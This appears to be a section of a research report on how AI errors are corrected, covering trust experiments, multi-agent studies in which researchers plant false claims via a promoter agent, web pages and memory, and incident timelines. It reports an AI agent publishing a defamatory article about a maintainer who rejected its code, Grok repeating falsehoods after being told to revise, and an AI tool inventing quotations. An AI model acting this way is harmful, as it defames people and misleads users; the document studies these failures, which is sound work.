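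In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) used much the same method on conspiracy theories in general and found that the label made no meaningful difference. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health, or have become warier over time. If they are right about health, a notice about a wrong drug dose might work better signed by a named pharmacist than by the chatbot, but nobody has tested that.

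### When a chatbot retracts its own statement

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, ran the experiment closest to a chatbot company's situation. In it, 120 people chatted with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and favourite food. Drew then told them something false, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, one group got a correction from Drew, another from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry, and a third from a web page.

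| Who corrected the error | Fall in belief (7-point scale) | Drew's trustworthiness afterwards (out of 7) | Drew's expertise afterwards (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

People believed the retraction. The experiment had no uncorrected group, but second thoughts alone are unlikely to explain a fall in belief of nearly three points. The three corrections did not differ significantly in how far they lowered belief, but the reported statistics imply only about 34 people in each group, so the researchers could easily have missed a difference of half a point.

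Participants trusted Drew about 0.6 standard deviations more when it corrected itself than when someone else corrected it. Some took the self-correction as a sign of honesty. One participant who heard the truth from Dr. Kerry decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie".

Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction fixed the error without damaging Drew's credibility, but they measured trust only at the end. Trust may have fallen in all three groups, and least in Drew's. A company could also say nothing and hope that nobody else does. Every group in the experiment learned of the error, so we can't tell from it whether a company that admits an error loses trust compared with one that stays silent. If users will hear the truth anyway, the company is better off telling them first.

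Keeping users' trust is good for the company, but it helps users only if the chatbot is trustworthy. One participant said Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", but Drew's correction didn't show that. A real chatbot can apologise in one conversation and repeat the error in the next unless someone fixes the cause.

### Grok and personal attacks

People may hesitate to correct a stranger if they expect insults in return. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 replies in which users disputed a false claim in their own words with 50 in which they called on Grok. The claims covered five heated topics, such as vaccines and election denial. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 direct corrections had drawn at least one personal attack, while none of the Grok corrections had.

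A gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the sample is too small to give precise rates. Zero attacks in 50 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent, and 36 in 50 is compatible with a rate between about 58 and 84 per cent. Each topic had only ten Grok cases, so the true rate for a single topic could be as high as 31 per cent.

The main problem, which a bigger sample wouldn't solve, is that the two kinds of reply differ in more than Grok's involvement. Caramancion counted users who merely asked Grok whether a claim was true, and a question gives the original poster less to take offence at than a contradiction does. People who call on Grok may also be calmer to begin with. The sample also included only corrections that had received a reply. If Grok's own answer counted as a reply, some of the Grok cases may have had no human replies, and so no chance of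 an insult.

The study also didn't measure whether anyone believed the corrections. If calling on Grok does protect people from abuse, more of them might be willing to correct falsehoods, and to do so sooner. That would help only when Grok is right, and its ratings matched those of professional fact-checkers little more than half the time.

### How many people each channel reaches

A label on a false post mostly reaches people who see the post after the label is added. *Needs More Ratings* cites evidence that notes on X have typically appeared after about 80 per cent of a post's engagement, though Slaughter and colleagues found that about 37 per cent of views came after the note. People trust a note about the specific post more than a generic flag, according to research that Miller and colleagues cite. People who notice a label may not remember what it was attached to. About 90 per cent of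 Horne's participants said they had seen warnings, but on average they correctly recalled only 60 per cent of the headlines that had carried one.

A public reply usually reaches far fewer people. The median Grok reply in Bobek and colleagues' data got 44 views. If a correction under the Arizona screenshot got the same number, it would reach at most 1.5 per cent of the 3,000 people who saw the false date.

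Platforms can send corrections directly to people who have already seen a falsehood. In one of the few studies of this approach, commissioned by the campaign group Avaaz, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood found that corrections reduced belief in false information by 50 per cent on average and by as much as 61 per cent. Avaaz had an interest in the result because it had been pressing platforms to send such notices. A company also can't tell from these results how many of its users would open a real notice. VentureBeat reported during the pandemic that Facebook planned to alert users who had been exposed to coronavirus misinformation, so at least one very large platform considered the idea practical.

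Independent evidence is scarce. Courchesne and colleagues found few credible studies of platforms that notified users about disinformation they had interacted with. Only 6 per cent of the studies in their review measured real-world behaviour, and 2 per cent measured behaviour online. Product recalls are a useful comparison because makers often have to contact people who have already bought the product. But buyers usually have to return the product or arrange a repair, which is more trouble than changing a date in a diary. The share of buyers who respond to a recall therefore probably understates the share of people who would act on a notice about a wrong deadline.

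| Channel | Whom it can reach | Share reached | Effect on those it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label or note on the original | People who see the post later | About 37% of views on X | Trust in false posts 0.27 to 0.43 standard deviations lower (Horne) |
| Public reply | Readers of the thread | Often very few, with a median of 44 views for Grok | Small for short replies by users (Altay and colleagues) |
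| Banner in the app | Everyone who opens the app | No good estimate | No good estimate |
| Message in the same conversation | The person who asked, if they return | No good estimate | Belief 2.8 points lower on a 7-point scale (Sen and Lee) |
| Direct notice | Anyone the company can identify | No good estimate | Belief about 50% lower (Avaaz) |

The effects in the last column were measured on different scales and for different falsehoods, so they can't be used to rank the channels. The third column has a bigger gap, which a company could fill fairly easily by counting how many users open a correction and how soon.

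Until then, a rough calculation suggests choosing the channel before the source. In the full samples of Horne's and Ballot and colleagues' experiments, the best source had less than twice the effect of the worst. Channels can differ far more in reach. If a direct notice reaches 60 per cent of the people at risk in time and persuades half of them, it corrects 30 per cent. A public reply from the county might persuade 90 per cent of its readers, but if it reaches 1.5 per cent of the people at risk, it corrects just over 1 per cent.

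### Matching the source and channel to the deployment

For a private chat assistant, the evidence best supports having the chatbot retract the falsehood in the same conversation and alerting the user by email or phone, since they may not reopen the chat. People believed Drew about as readily as an expert, and only the company knows who received the wrong answer. The message should also link to an official page, which adds an expert source that most people trust. No experiment described here compares an official body directly with a chatbot or its maker, so the case for the link rests on the general findings about credibility.

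The best way to correct a public reply bot's error depends on how many people saw it. A note on the false post has the best evidence from real use, which shows that notes slow reposting. Americans also seem to support labelling content more than removing it, according to a survey of 1,010 social media users in *Public Support for Misinformation Interventions Depends On Perceived Fairness, Effectiveness, and Intrusiveness* (King, Phillips and Carley, 2026). But most of a bot's errors have too few readers to attract a note, and the bot can correct those itself in a reply to the person who asked.

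| Deployment | Best-supported source and channel | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public reply bot | A specific note from independent raters if many people saw the error; otherwise the bot's own reply to the asker | Good for notes, weak for the bot's reply |
| Private chat assistant | The chatbot, in the same conversation, with an alert and an official link | One small experiment on self-correction, plus Avaaz's study of notices |
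| Search summary | The search company, in a correction above the results for the same search, with an official link | No direct test |
| Agent that publishes or acts | The publisher, in a correction on the article; the company, in a direct message to anyone who received a false form or email | Label experiments and corrective adverts |
| Chain of agents | The company that runs the chain, in a direct message to whoever received the final output | By analogy only |

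The search company has the hardest task, because many of the people it misled will never search for the same thing again. It could message those who were signed in, if it recorded which summary each of them saw. For everyone else, it would have to rely on a banner or news coverage, which would mostly reach people who never received the wrong answer.

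## Experiments with groups of AI agents

A correction can reach every person who saw a falsehood and still miss the AI agents that received the falsehood, and those agents may keep repeating it to new people. Researchers study this by planting an error in a small group of agents and recording which agents adopt it. Some have also tested what removes the error.

### Messages, memories and web pages

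Suppose an agent that writes voter guides gets the Arizona deadline wrong. It might send the date in a message to a second agent that is compiling an election calendar. The second agent might store the date in its memory, the notes it keeps between tasks, and reuse it weeks later. The first agent might also publish its guide online, where another company's chatbot could find the date through a web search.

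When agents publish articles repeating a claim, a single source can look like several. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which one agent promoted a nonexistent product, the Xiaomi Smart Band Rowan, to five others. One of the five, which ran on GPT-5.5, first said it was uncertain because only one page mentioned the Rowan and its other search results described different wristbands. In the next round, its search returned three articles about the Rowan, all by agents in the group, and another agent sent it a message accepting the claim. It then accepted the claim too and published its own article.

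### Spread within a working group

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested whether agents that work together correct an error or amplify it. In their model, each agent that has adopted the error has a chance β, in every round, of passing it to each agent that reads its output. An agent that reads the output of k affected colleagues therefore adopts the error with a probability of

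1 − (1 − β)^k

For five agents that all read one another's output, the researchers estimated β at 0.37. One affected colleague would then pass the error on 37 per cent of the time, two would do so 60 per cent of the time and three 75 per cent. Agents also drop the error at a rate δ, for example by correcting themselves. While few agents are affected, the error grows if

β × ρ > δ

Here ρ, the spectral radius of the network, measures how well connected the agents are. It is 4 for five agents that all read one another's output, and 2 for a coordinator that exchanges messages with four workers. The ratio of βρ to δ works much like a reproduction number. In the fully connected group, βρ was 1.48 and δ was 0.025, so the error should spread very quickly, reaching about four of the five agents after two rounds according to the model.

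The condition fails for one-way chains, in which each agent reads only the output of the one before. No message returns to an earlier agent, so ρ is zero and the condition predicts no growth. Yet the error reached 92 per cent of agents in the researchers' five-agent chain, because it needed to pass each link only once. A company therefore can't use the condition to show that a chain is safe. The estimates of β and δ also come from tests with a meaningless codeword, which gave the agents nothing to dispute.

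Xie and colleagues then tried a more realistic error in six popular frameworks, software toolkits for dividing a job among agents. Each group had three or four agents, with roles such as planner, programmer and reviewer. The researchers put an out-of-date notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions. In five frameworks every agent came to rely on the notice, and in the sixth an average of 89.2 per cent did. A reviewer didn't reliably stop the spread, probably because it had no independent way to learn that the notice was out of date.

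How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks with a coordinator and several workers, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent. An error that began with a worker reached an average of 9.7 per cent of agents in one framework and 15.9 per cent in the other. A company that finds an error in such a system should therefore check the coordinator's instructions and sources first.

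A false claim seldom reached the final output when the researchers inserted it as an ordinary message instead of an instruction. The main exception was one framework on rule-following problems, where the claim reached the output in 47 per cent of runs. The near-total spread seen with instructions is therefore a better guide to the effects of a company leaving an old policy in an agent's instructions than to those of one agent making a stray mistake.

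To study timing, Xie and colleagues intervened at the second, fourth or sixth step of a job. By then, an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of output, respectively, already contained the error. A later correction therefore leaves more output to fix, but the researchers did not measure whether it was also less likely to succeed.

A person could rarely step in so early. Runs without any protection averaged 41 seconds in another part of the study, so a correction during the job has to be automatic. The researchers built a filter that splits each message into separate claims, checks them and sends false ones back to the agent that wrote them. With its strictest setting, about 94 per cent of runs ended without the error in the final output. Detecting errors did almost no good if the agents could keep working from them. When the researchers kept the checks but switched off the blocking of false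 claims, only 3 per cent of runs ended without the error, compared with 2 per cent without any filter.

### Groups with no hostile members

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studied groups in which no agent was told to deceive. Three copies of a model answered a question, discussed it and then voted. Before the discussion, one, two or all three read a false passage about the question. For comparison, the researchers had three copies answer independently, with the same number reading the passage, and took the majority answer.

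When only one of the three agents had read the passage, discussion was never significantly better than an independent vote. On moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others instead of being outvoted. When two or all three agents had read the passage, discussion helped in most cases, by up to 24 points. But a group in which all three had read it still did much worse than a single agent that hadn't.

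The misinformed agent was no more persuasive than any other agent that disagreed with the group. It had more influence because it disagreed more often. The order of speaking also mattered, as other agents adopted its answer in 24 to 62 per cent of cases when it spoke last but in no more than 17 per cent when it spoke first.

Some results are encouraging for correction. On a test of common sense, giving a true passage to one of three agents produced 48 to 81 per cent of the improvement from giving it to all three, while giving a false passage to one agent produced only 25 to 28 per cent of the loss from giving it to all three. On a trivia test, the difference was smaller, and it was absent for one of the three models. A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points when all three agents had read a false passage, and did not significantly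 lower accuracy when the passage was true. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never raised accuracy.

These groups resisted a single error better than those Xie and colleagues tested, even though Becker and colleagues deliberately chose especially misleading passages. One likely reason is that the debating agents could often answer from what they had learned in training. An agent can't rely on its training to know whether a data source has moved or a state has recently changed a deadline.

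### Invented claims on a shared web

Yu and colleagues gave their agents all three channels: messages, private memories and a small simulated web. They invented 540 false claims, including one that the pop group IVE had added a seventh member called Sohwa. In each trial, they instructed one agent to promote a claim to five others for ten rounds. In every round, the agents searched the web, exchanged messages and updated their memories. The promoter then published another supporting article, and so did any other agent that accepted the claim.

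When the researchers simply asked the ten models about the claims, the models accepted at most 9.1 per cent of them. After ten rounds in a group, they accepted between 33.7 and 96.0 per cent, depending on the model and on which agents could message one another. The average across three network layouts was 35 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 50 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 94.5 per cent for Qwen3-32B. The Qwen models accepted even logically or physically impossible claims 82 per cent of the time.

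The quality of the promoter's writing may matter too. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 accepted 47 per cent of the claims when the promoter ran on the same model. In a sample of 100 claims, they accepted only 10 per cent when the promoter ran on Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model.

Most of the spread came from web search. Qwen3-8B agents accepted 85.0 per cent of claims when they could only search the web, 27.5 per cent when they could only exchange messages and 6.6 per cent when they had only their memories. With all three channels, they accepted 84.4 per cent.

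Relays between agents contributed little. When the five ordinary agents published nothing, acceptance was still 83.1 per cent, so the promoter's own articles were enough to produce this level. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) reports a similar result for a memory that several agents share. In one setting, stopping the agents from writing to the memory removed most of what they contributed but at most one false entry. A company that silences every agent in a group may therefore lose much useful output without removing the error.

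When the researchers withdrew the promoter halfway through, acceptance changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points over the next five rounds. This was true at every level of plausibility and in both of the small models they tested. The false articles were still online, and the agents kept finding them.

The researchers then tested ways of reducing acceptance, using Qwen3-8B. In every row of the table, the promoter stops halfway.

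| Measure | Claims accepted at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| "Official source" labels on the original web pages, from the start | 83.4% |
| A reminder to judge independently, from the start | 79.7% |
| One article refuting the claim, from round 6 | 57.1% |
| A notice to every agent that the claim is false, from round 6 | 27.8% |

Corrections of the specific claim worked far better than general precautions, as they did with people. The notice probably did best because it reached every agent. An agent saw the refutation only if it was among the three search results shown to that agent. At the acceptance rates in this experiment, the group would have published about 25 articles supporting the claim by then.

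Yu and colleagues left those articles online, so their experiment doesn't show how much lower acceptance would have been if they had also deleted the articles. They began both corrections at the same point, so the experiment also doesn't show whether an earlier correction would have worked better.

Accepting a claim also affected the agents' advice. In a follow-up test, the researchers asked them for three recommendations in the relevant category, such as three members of IVE to follow. The agents included the invented name in 13 to 76 per cent of their answers, depending on the model. In 2026, several commercial AI assistants similarly recommended a fitness band that didn't exist.

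### Articles that repeat an error without endorsing it

An article can pass on an error that its writer doesn't endorse. Suppose an agent finds two dates for the Arizona deadline and writes that some guides give Tuesday the 10th and others Sunday the 8th. The article doesn't say that the deadline is Tuesday, but the next agent could read it and say so.

In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) measured this effect with twelve facts, such as the city where NASA held a briefing about Mars in 2015. Over five rounds, AI writers produced short articles from a mixture of three false reports for every correct one. From the third round, some writers also received the previous round's articles, while others instead received more outside reports in the same proportion.

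| Final articles, out of 96 in each group | With outside reports instead | With earlier articles returned | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain the complete false claim | 85 | 92 | +7.29 |
| Endorse the false claim | 22 | 14 | −8.33 |

The rise in complete false claims is statistically significant, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.1 to 13.5 points. The fall in endorsement could be due to chance, since its interval runs from a fall of 22.9 points to a rise of 6.3. Six of the seven additional articles with the false claim came from one model, Kimi-K2.6, and two of the other three models showed no change. Because so much of the incoming material was false, most articles in both groups contained the false claim, which left little room for an increase.

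The articles about the NASA briefing show how the wording can change while the error remains. The briefing took place in Washington, but the false reports placed it in Houston. When earlier articles were reused as inputs, all eight final articles mentioned Houston without rejecting it, compared with six of eight in the other group. None of the eight endorsed Houston as the location, compared with two in the other group. One writer reported that "most community posts place the event in Houston", which accurately described its sources but still passed on the wrong city.

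Liu also tried removing the false detail from old articles, for example by changing "place the event in Houston" to "place it in one location". This made almost no difference. In one run, 35 of 48 new articles contained the false claim without rejecting it when the old articles kept the detail, and 36 did when it was removed. In a second run, the count was 36 either way. The writers could still get the detail from the outside reports, which kept arriving.

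Together, the experiments by Liu and by Yu and colleagues show that a company has to both stop the source of an error and clean up that source's old articles, because either step does little without the other.

A company should also be careful about how it words a correction that other AI agents may read. "Sources differ on the deadline" leaves both dates as possible answers. "The deadline is Sunday the 8th, and guides that give Tuesday the 10th are wrong" also repeats the false date, but says that it is wrong. The experiments with people also support the second wording.

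### Errors that stay in memory

A chatbot can stop mentioning an error and still keep it in memory. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted an error in the third turn of simulated conversations with two small models. The error appeared in the next reply about 60 percentage points more often than in conversations where it had not been planted, but after twelve turns the difference had fallen to 4 to 7 points. The error lasted longer in the models' memories, and a direct question could bring it back.

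How a system stores its memories affects how long an error lasts. The error gradually disappeared when a model kept rewriting a single summary, but it remained when the model stored each exchange as a separate entry.

Xiao and colleagues also compared repairs made three turns after the error. Restoring the correct version of the conversation removed 27.5 per cent of the error's remaining effect on answers to direct questions. Restoring the memory removed 70.2 per cent, and doing both removed 98.3 per cent. A chatbot that corrects itself in the chat may therefore repeat the error later unless the company also corrects the chatbot's memory. The researchers kept only conversations in which the error had entered the memory, so they did not measure how often errors enter it.

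An agent may also draw conclusions from a false fact before anyone corrects it. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated supply-chain assistant 24 facts, six of them wrong, and had it store its conclusions. After the researchers corrected the wrong facts but left the outdated conclusions in memory, the assistant answered 90.7 per cent of the affected questions correctly. When they also removed the outdated conclusions, it answered 99.6 per cent correctly.

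In this experiment, the researchers waited 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps before correcting a wrong fact. The longer they waited, the more conclusions the assistant had based on it, and the less it helped to correct only that fact.

A company doesn't have to erase everything that depends on a wrong fact. Only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact were wrong afterwards, because many had enough support from other facts. When a language model noted which facts supported each conclusion, the researchers could use the notes to find at least 95 per cent of the wrong conclusions. But these conclusions followed simple logical rules, and a company might find it harder to trace conclusions in ordinary prose.

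Tracing works only if the system has kept the necessary records. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) warns that when a summary keeps a mistaken conclusion but drops its source, the error remains and the information needed to correct it is lost. *MemTX* (2026) describes a system that follows a retracted belief to the summaries and actions based on it. The system can't find links that nobody recorded, and it can't reverse some actions, such as a refund that has already gone through.

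Records can also help a company find the error. *MemDoctor* (2026) found that 80 per cent of planted distortions were still in memory at the end of a conversation, but that 97 per cent of the resulting wrong answers cited the altered record. An engineer could start from one of those answers and look up the record it cites.

A company should then test the agent again some time later. *KEEPER* (2026) gives an example of an agent whose memory placed it in a bathroom when it was in a kitchen. One update corrected the location, but a later update made it wrong again, though the surroundings had not changed.

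### How closely the groups resemble deployed systems

The frameworks that Xie and colleagues tested are real products, and companies can give agents much the same roles as in the experiment. But the groups in all these experiments were small, with at most ten agents. Group size may matter less when agents come across an error while searching, since each agent can find the same page without hearing from the others. In a version of Yu and colleagues' experiment with nine ordinary agents instead of five, one promoter still got 83.4 per cent acceptance.

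The promoter is less realistic because it was instructed never to change its position and published a new article in every round. A chatbot with a stable error also repeats the same falsehood, but usually only when somebody asks. An agent that automatically publishes voter guides would be a closer match, especially if it covered the same deadline on many pages.

The planted claims probably make agents look more gullible than they would be about most real topics. Yu and colleagues invented the subjects of the claims and checked that no background page mentioned them, so nothing on the simulated web contradicted the promoter. On the real web, an agent looking for the Arizona deadline could find the county's own page. Breaking news is more like the experiment, because the first false accounts may appear before any reliable ones. The Arizona error falls in between, because the current rule existed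 but chatbots seemed to have trouble finding it.

The tests of withdrawal and correction also used small models. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted far fewer claims than Qwen3-8B in the main experiment, and nobody has tested whether a notice would correct it more easily. The finding that 28 per cent of agents ignored a correction may therefore not apply to deployed agents. The finding that an error can survive after its source stops is more likely to apply, because a page or a stored note remains available whatever model reads it.

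### What a repair has to reach

Suppose the company behind the voter-guide agent discovers the wrong deadline on Saturday. Correcting the agent's instructions would stop it from writing new guides with the old date, but the company would also have to correct the guides already online and any conclusions the agent had stored, such as a reminder schedule based on Tuesday. If the agent had sent the date to other agents in the same system, the company could send each of them a correction similar to the notice that worked best in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

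The company can change what another company's chatbot finds, even though it can't edit the chatbot itself. Replacing the false text with a correction at the same web address is probably better than deleting the page. A chatbot that had stored the wrong date might search again before answering, and it would then read that the date was wrong. If the page had been deleted, the chatbot might find nothing to contradict its memory.

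The company could then ask the leading chatbots for the deadline, using several wordings, and contact the operators of any that still gave Tuesday. A voter who relies on one of those chatbots benefits from the correction only once that chatbot stops giving the wrong date, however quickly the company repaired its own agent.

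## Incident records of how long corrections took

Researchers running an experiment know exactly when an error began and when the correction arrived, but the times for a real incident have to be pieced together from officials' letters, company statements, news reports and the posts themselves. Outsiders can usually tell when a false answer became public, and sometimes when the AI system stopped giving it, but rarely when the company first knew about it. Still, several incidents since 2024 have timelines detailed enough to suggest whether detecting the error, fixing it or notifying people took longest.

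### Quick discovery and slow repair

President Joe Biden withdrew from the US presidential race on 21 July 2024. Within hours, people were sharing Grok's false claim that the ballot deadline had passed in nine states. All nine still allowed changes to the candidates on the ballot. In a letter to X's owner, Elon Musk, the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024) and four counterparts wrote that Grok repeated the claim until 31 July, ten days after Biden withdrew.

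Nobody has published a record of who first told X about the false answer. But the answer was already public on the first day, so somebody could probably have noticed it early in the ten days. If interest in the ballots faded as quickly as interest in the news events described earlier, Grok had already given most of its wrong answers by the time of the repair.

The officials wrote their letter on 5 August, so it can't have caused the correction, but it apparently led to a precaution. They had asked X to send people with election questions to an official website, and on 26 August Fernando (2024) reported in *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot* that Grok now put a link to Vote.gov above its answers. The link could protect people from Grok's next mistake about voting, but nobody would learn from it that the earlier answer had been wrong.

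Apple took longer to act. Its iPhones used AI to condense news alerts into short summaries, which seemed to come from the news organisations' own apps. In December 2024, one summary under the BBC's logo falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, the broadcaster complained that month but got no response until January, when Apple promised an update to make clearer that AI had written the summaries. Critics called that inadequate, and Apple then switched the feature off for news and entertainment apps.

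Axios' *Apple pauses AI-generated news alerts after headline notification errors* (2025) dates Apple's decision to 16 January. Willison (2024) was discussing the Mangione alert on his software blog by 14 December, so at least 33 days passed between the alert and the decision. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) reports that during this time other summaries under the BBC's logo falsely announced that Luke Littler had won a darts final he had not yet played and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. The change applied at first only to people testing the next version of Apple's software, and everyone else had to wait for the update.

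Switching off the feature prevented new errors but did not correct the false alerts people had already seen. Those readers needed a second alert, and Apple did not announce one. It might not have known whom to send it to. TheWrap's *Apple AI-Generated News Alert Falsely Claims Luigi Mangione Shot Himself* says that the alert went to an unknown number of people, and Willison understood that each phone generated its own summaries. If so, Apple may have had no central record of the summaries, in which case it would also have depended on outsiders to detect errors.

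### Corrections that did not last

Grok sometimes gives one user a correct answer and then repeats an earlier error to another. On 26 July 2025, the Associated Press photographer Abdel Kareem Hana photographed a girl begging for food in Gaza City. An X post with the picture appeared the next day and drew more than five million views. When users asked Grok about the picture, Grok said it showed a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq in 2014.

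Dirga (2025), in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, gives times for two later replies. At 2.59 a.m. on 28 July, after users had objected and added context notes, Grok posted a correct answer naming the photographer, the date and the city. At 9.18 a.m. on 29 July, it again told someone that the girl was Yazidi. If both times are in the same time zone, the replies were just over 30 hours apart. The first reply corrected the falsehood for people who read that thread, but it was not a repair, because Grok repeated the claim afterwards.

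Grok's wrong answers also gave different dates for the picture. It was dated to 10 August 2014 in a reply quoted in *Grok gets it wrong on Gaza's malnourished kids* (DW, 2025), and to 11 August in one that Dirga quotes. An automatic detector that checks for inconsistent answers might have flagged the changing dates. It would have been less likely to catch the more serious mistake, because the wrong country and year stayed the same.

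Much the same thing happened a week later with a picture of Mariam Dawwas, a starving nine-year-old whom a photographer for the news agency AFP had met in Gaza City on 2 August. Grok identified her as a Yemeni child in 2018. *Grok, is that Gaza?*, by Orsini and Mahieddine, reports that Grok eventually posted a reply acknowledging the error, then repeated the false claim the next day. Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, also placed the picture in Yemen. Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in the ethics of technology, told AFP that a chatbot may not change its answer when a user explains the mistake, because its training has not changed.

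RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* describes an error that Grok repeated after a senior manager at X told it to revise its answer. After Israeli strikes on Tehran in March 2026, a genuine video showed fire burning in drainage canals along a city street. Grok identified it as footage of a 2017 wildfire in Los Angeles. Users added notes to Grok's reply and posted footage of the real wildfire for comparison. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, then publicly told Grok to revise its answer in line with the note. Grok replied that it had checked its sources again, and repeated the claim.

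The company therefore knew about the error but still had to fix it. Bier's public reply to the chatbot doesn't do that, though he may also have asked engineers to fix it. X did not answer RTÉ's questions. It can act on many of Grok's replies at once. After Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, xAI, the company that makes it, announced that it was removing the posts and would block hate speech before Grok posted it.

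These errors came when many people were relying on Grok. On 28 February, the first day of the war, mentions of Grok on X rose to 1.8 million from a daily average of 1.27 million. On 5 March, Musk encouraged users to check any post with Grok. Three days later, a user asked about a video of a fire at Glasgow's main railway station, and Grok identified it as a building in Tel Aviv after an Iranian missile attack. It later changed its answer to a 2024 house fire in Tel Aviv, which was also wrong.

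According to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv*, Grok has since posted an apology for misidentifying the video, and the first false reply is no longer online. Deleting the reply kept new readers from seeing it there, but anyone who had already read it and came back to the thread would find no correction in its place.

### A correction from outside the company

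In one case, Grok stopped repeating an error within about two days, apparently because a journalist had published the truth where Grok could find it. Jacobson and Tuquero (2025), in *Ted Cruz said MSNBC footage was from 2017*, used a television monitoring service to establish that the news channel MSNBC showed a large protest in Boston at about 11.35 a.m. on 18 October 2025. An AI program wrongly dated this footage to 2017 in the proposed Community Note described earlier. The program probably wrote the note that same day, because the text that the fact-checking site Lead Stories quotes from it refers to "today's" rally.

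On the BBC's fact-checking page, Copeland, Ma and Malhotra traced Grok's version of the claim to this note. None of the note's three links supported the claim about the footage. PolitiFact (2025) also found that some of Grok's replies repeated the note. So the falsehood passed from one AI agent to another and then to people, much as errors did in the experiments with groups of agents.

After a BBC journalist posted about the mistake on X, Grok began giving the correct date and citing the BBC. The BBC reported this at 11.16 a.m. British time on 20 October, less than 43 hours after the broadcast. Detecting the mistake seems to have taken most of that time, because Grok changed its answer soon after someone investigated the footage and posted the result. This is encouraging because people who can't edit a company's chatbot can still give it something accurate to cite.

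The correction still came too late to stop the most prominent posts repeating the claim. On 19 October, a widely shared X post accused MSNBC of fraud, and Senator Ted Cruz accused Democrats of dishonestly sharing old footage. To reach Cruz before he posted, a correction would have had to arrive within 12 to 36 hours of the broadcast, depending on when he posted that day. *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on "fact Checking AI"* (2025) notes that Cruz deleted his post without issuing a correction.

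### An agent whose operator nobody could find

People can recognize a statement as false immediately, yet it can stay online because nobody knows who controls the AI agent that made it. On Tuesday 10 February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The project required a person to be involved in any new code. The agent responded with an article that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh says the article also presented invented details as fact.

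The agent replied to the rejection with a link to the article, as Willison (2026) noted two days later, so Shambaugh didn't have to search for it. Shambaugh investigated the rest of the timeline in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog. Activity records showed that the agent worked for 59 hours without a long break, starting on Tuesday evening, and published the article eight hours in. That puts publication in the early hours of Wednesday 11 February. The agent apologised before the session ended, so within 51 hours of publishing the article, but left it online.

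Shambaugh publicly asked whoever ran the agent to contact him. The operator eventually did so anonymously, in mid-February according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, and called the project a "social experiment". Shambaugh writes on The Shamblog that the operator had kept the agent running for six days after the article appeared. The operator said their only response to the agent's reports of criticism was to tell it to act more professionally. Shambaugh reported that the agent's account was inactive the day after he noticed it, and Schneier (2026), in *Malicious AI*, had linked to that report by 20 February, so the account was inactive by 19 February at the latest.

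Repair in this case therefore took between six and eight days, if stopping the agent counts as the repair. The companies whose models the agent used were poorly placed to notice the problem, because its operator had switched between several of them and none could see everything it was doing. Although Shambaugh was the target of the falsehood, he asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, because he wanted a public record of what had happened.

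It remains uncertain how much of this the agent did on its own. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that it wrote and published the article without instructions, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. The delay in reaching the operator would have been much the same whether or not the operator directed the agent.

Press coverage of the affair then produced another false statement. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that on Friday 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica published an article with invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh. He spotted them and asked for a correction in a post that Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* preserves. By Sunday the site had withdrawn the article, and Ars Technica's *Editor's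 Note* (2026) says that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations.

Discovering the error, withdrawing the article and publishing a notice took about two days, over a weekend. It helped that the misquoted person was already following the coverage and that the site had a named editor and a policy against such material. But Ars Technica also removed the accurate parts of the article. Shambaugh asked it to restore the text and state exactly what had been wrong, because without those details some readers had concluded that the story about the agent was false.

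### How quickly a planted falsehood spread

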